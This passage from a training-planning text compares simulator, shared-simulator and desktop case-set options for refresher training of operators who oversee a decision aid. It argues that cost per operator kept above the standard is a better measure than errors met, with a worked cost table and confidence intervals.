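At an average of 2.5 sessions a year, half of the operators in the small unit would get two and half would get three. Both are far less frequent than one every seven weeks, the limit in the pilots' model for a skill that lasts six weeks. At that rate the simulator would mostly test people, and it is expensive for that purpose. The unit could drop the live day and give each operator an average of 12.5 sessions a year, or hold a live day every second year and average 7.5.

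A unit of 40 could also share a simulator with four others of the same size. Each operator would then get 8.5 sessions before travel costs, the same as in a single unit of 200. If travel and lost working time added $200 to each session, the $3,400 left per operator would still buy 5.7 sessions. Sharing would stop being worthwhile only if travel added more than $960 a session. Doing two sessions in one visit would save on travel but double the gap between visits, and booking could be difficult if all five units received the same software update in the same week.

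The desktop case set is probably the best choice for a small unit that wants to practise judging an aid's advice. Even at $400 a session, each operator would get about eight sessions. It wouldn't suit skills that depend on the equipment. A plant operator practising a start-up by hand needs controls that respond like the real ones, and a crew needs its radios. A small unit could use the case set all year and replace a live day with a day on a hired full simulator when it wants to rehearse a failure too dangerous to stage.

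### Why errors met are not proficiency

The number of errors operators meet is easy to count but also to inflate. If an instructor planted 12 errors in each session instead of six, the 20-session plan would contain 240 errors instead of 120, at no extra cost. The operators would not become twice as good, and the 40% error rate would make them even more suspicious of an aid that is right 95% of the time.

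An operator can also meet 120 errors and follow every one. Even an operator who does learn probably learns less from the hundredth error than from the first, given how much the students in Berlin learned from one missed alert. The count also treats a planted error as equal to a real one. If operators learned only a tenth as much from a planted error, the 60 in the mixed plan would equal six real ones, still six times as many as two live days provide. The advantage of simulator sessions for this one skill is therefore fairly robust, but the count leaves out what operators learn on the live day about colleagues, radios and authority.

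### Cost per operator kept above the standard

A better measure is the cost per operator the programme keeps above the standard. A unit could estimate this by randomly assigning operators to two plans for a year. It would then give everyone the 50-case test on random dates, without notice or a briefing. Random dates would show how many operators are ready on an ordinary day. Almost any plan would look good if operators were tested straight after a session.

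Suppose 20 operators follow a plan that costs $8,000 per operator, and 15 of them meet both parts of the standard when tested. Another 20 follow a plan that costs $5,000 per operator, and 12 of them meet both parts.

| Plan | Total cost | Above the standard | Cost for each operator above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 each | $160,000 | 15 of 20 | $10,667 |
| $5,000 each | $100,000 | 12 of 20 | $8,333 |

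Some of the cheaper plan's 12 operators might have stayed above the standard with no refresher, so that plan may not be the better choice it seems. A manager choosing between the two should weigh the extra cost against the extra proficient operators, which here means $60,000 for three, or $20,000 each. Whether that is worth paying depends on how often an operator below the standard would follow a wrong output, and what happens when one does. It may well be worth it for a radiologist who reads thousands of mammograms a year, while a unit that uses its aid once a month might prefer to have a second person check every decision.

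One small unit can't measure this difference reliably. With 20 operators on each plan, the 95% confidence interval for a gap between 75% and 60% runs from about −14 to +44 percentage points, so the more expensive plan might be worse. Five such units sharing a simulator could also pool their test results. With 100 operators on each plan, the interval for the same gap would be about 2 to 28 points.
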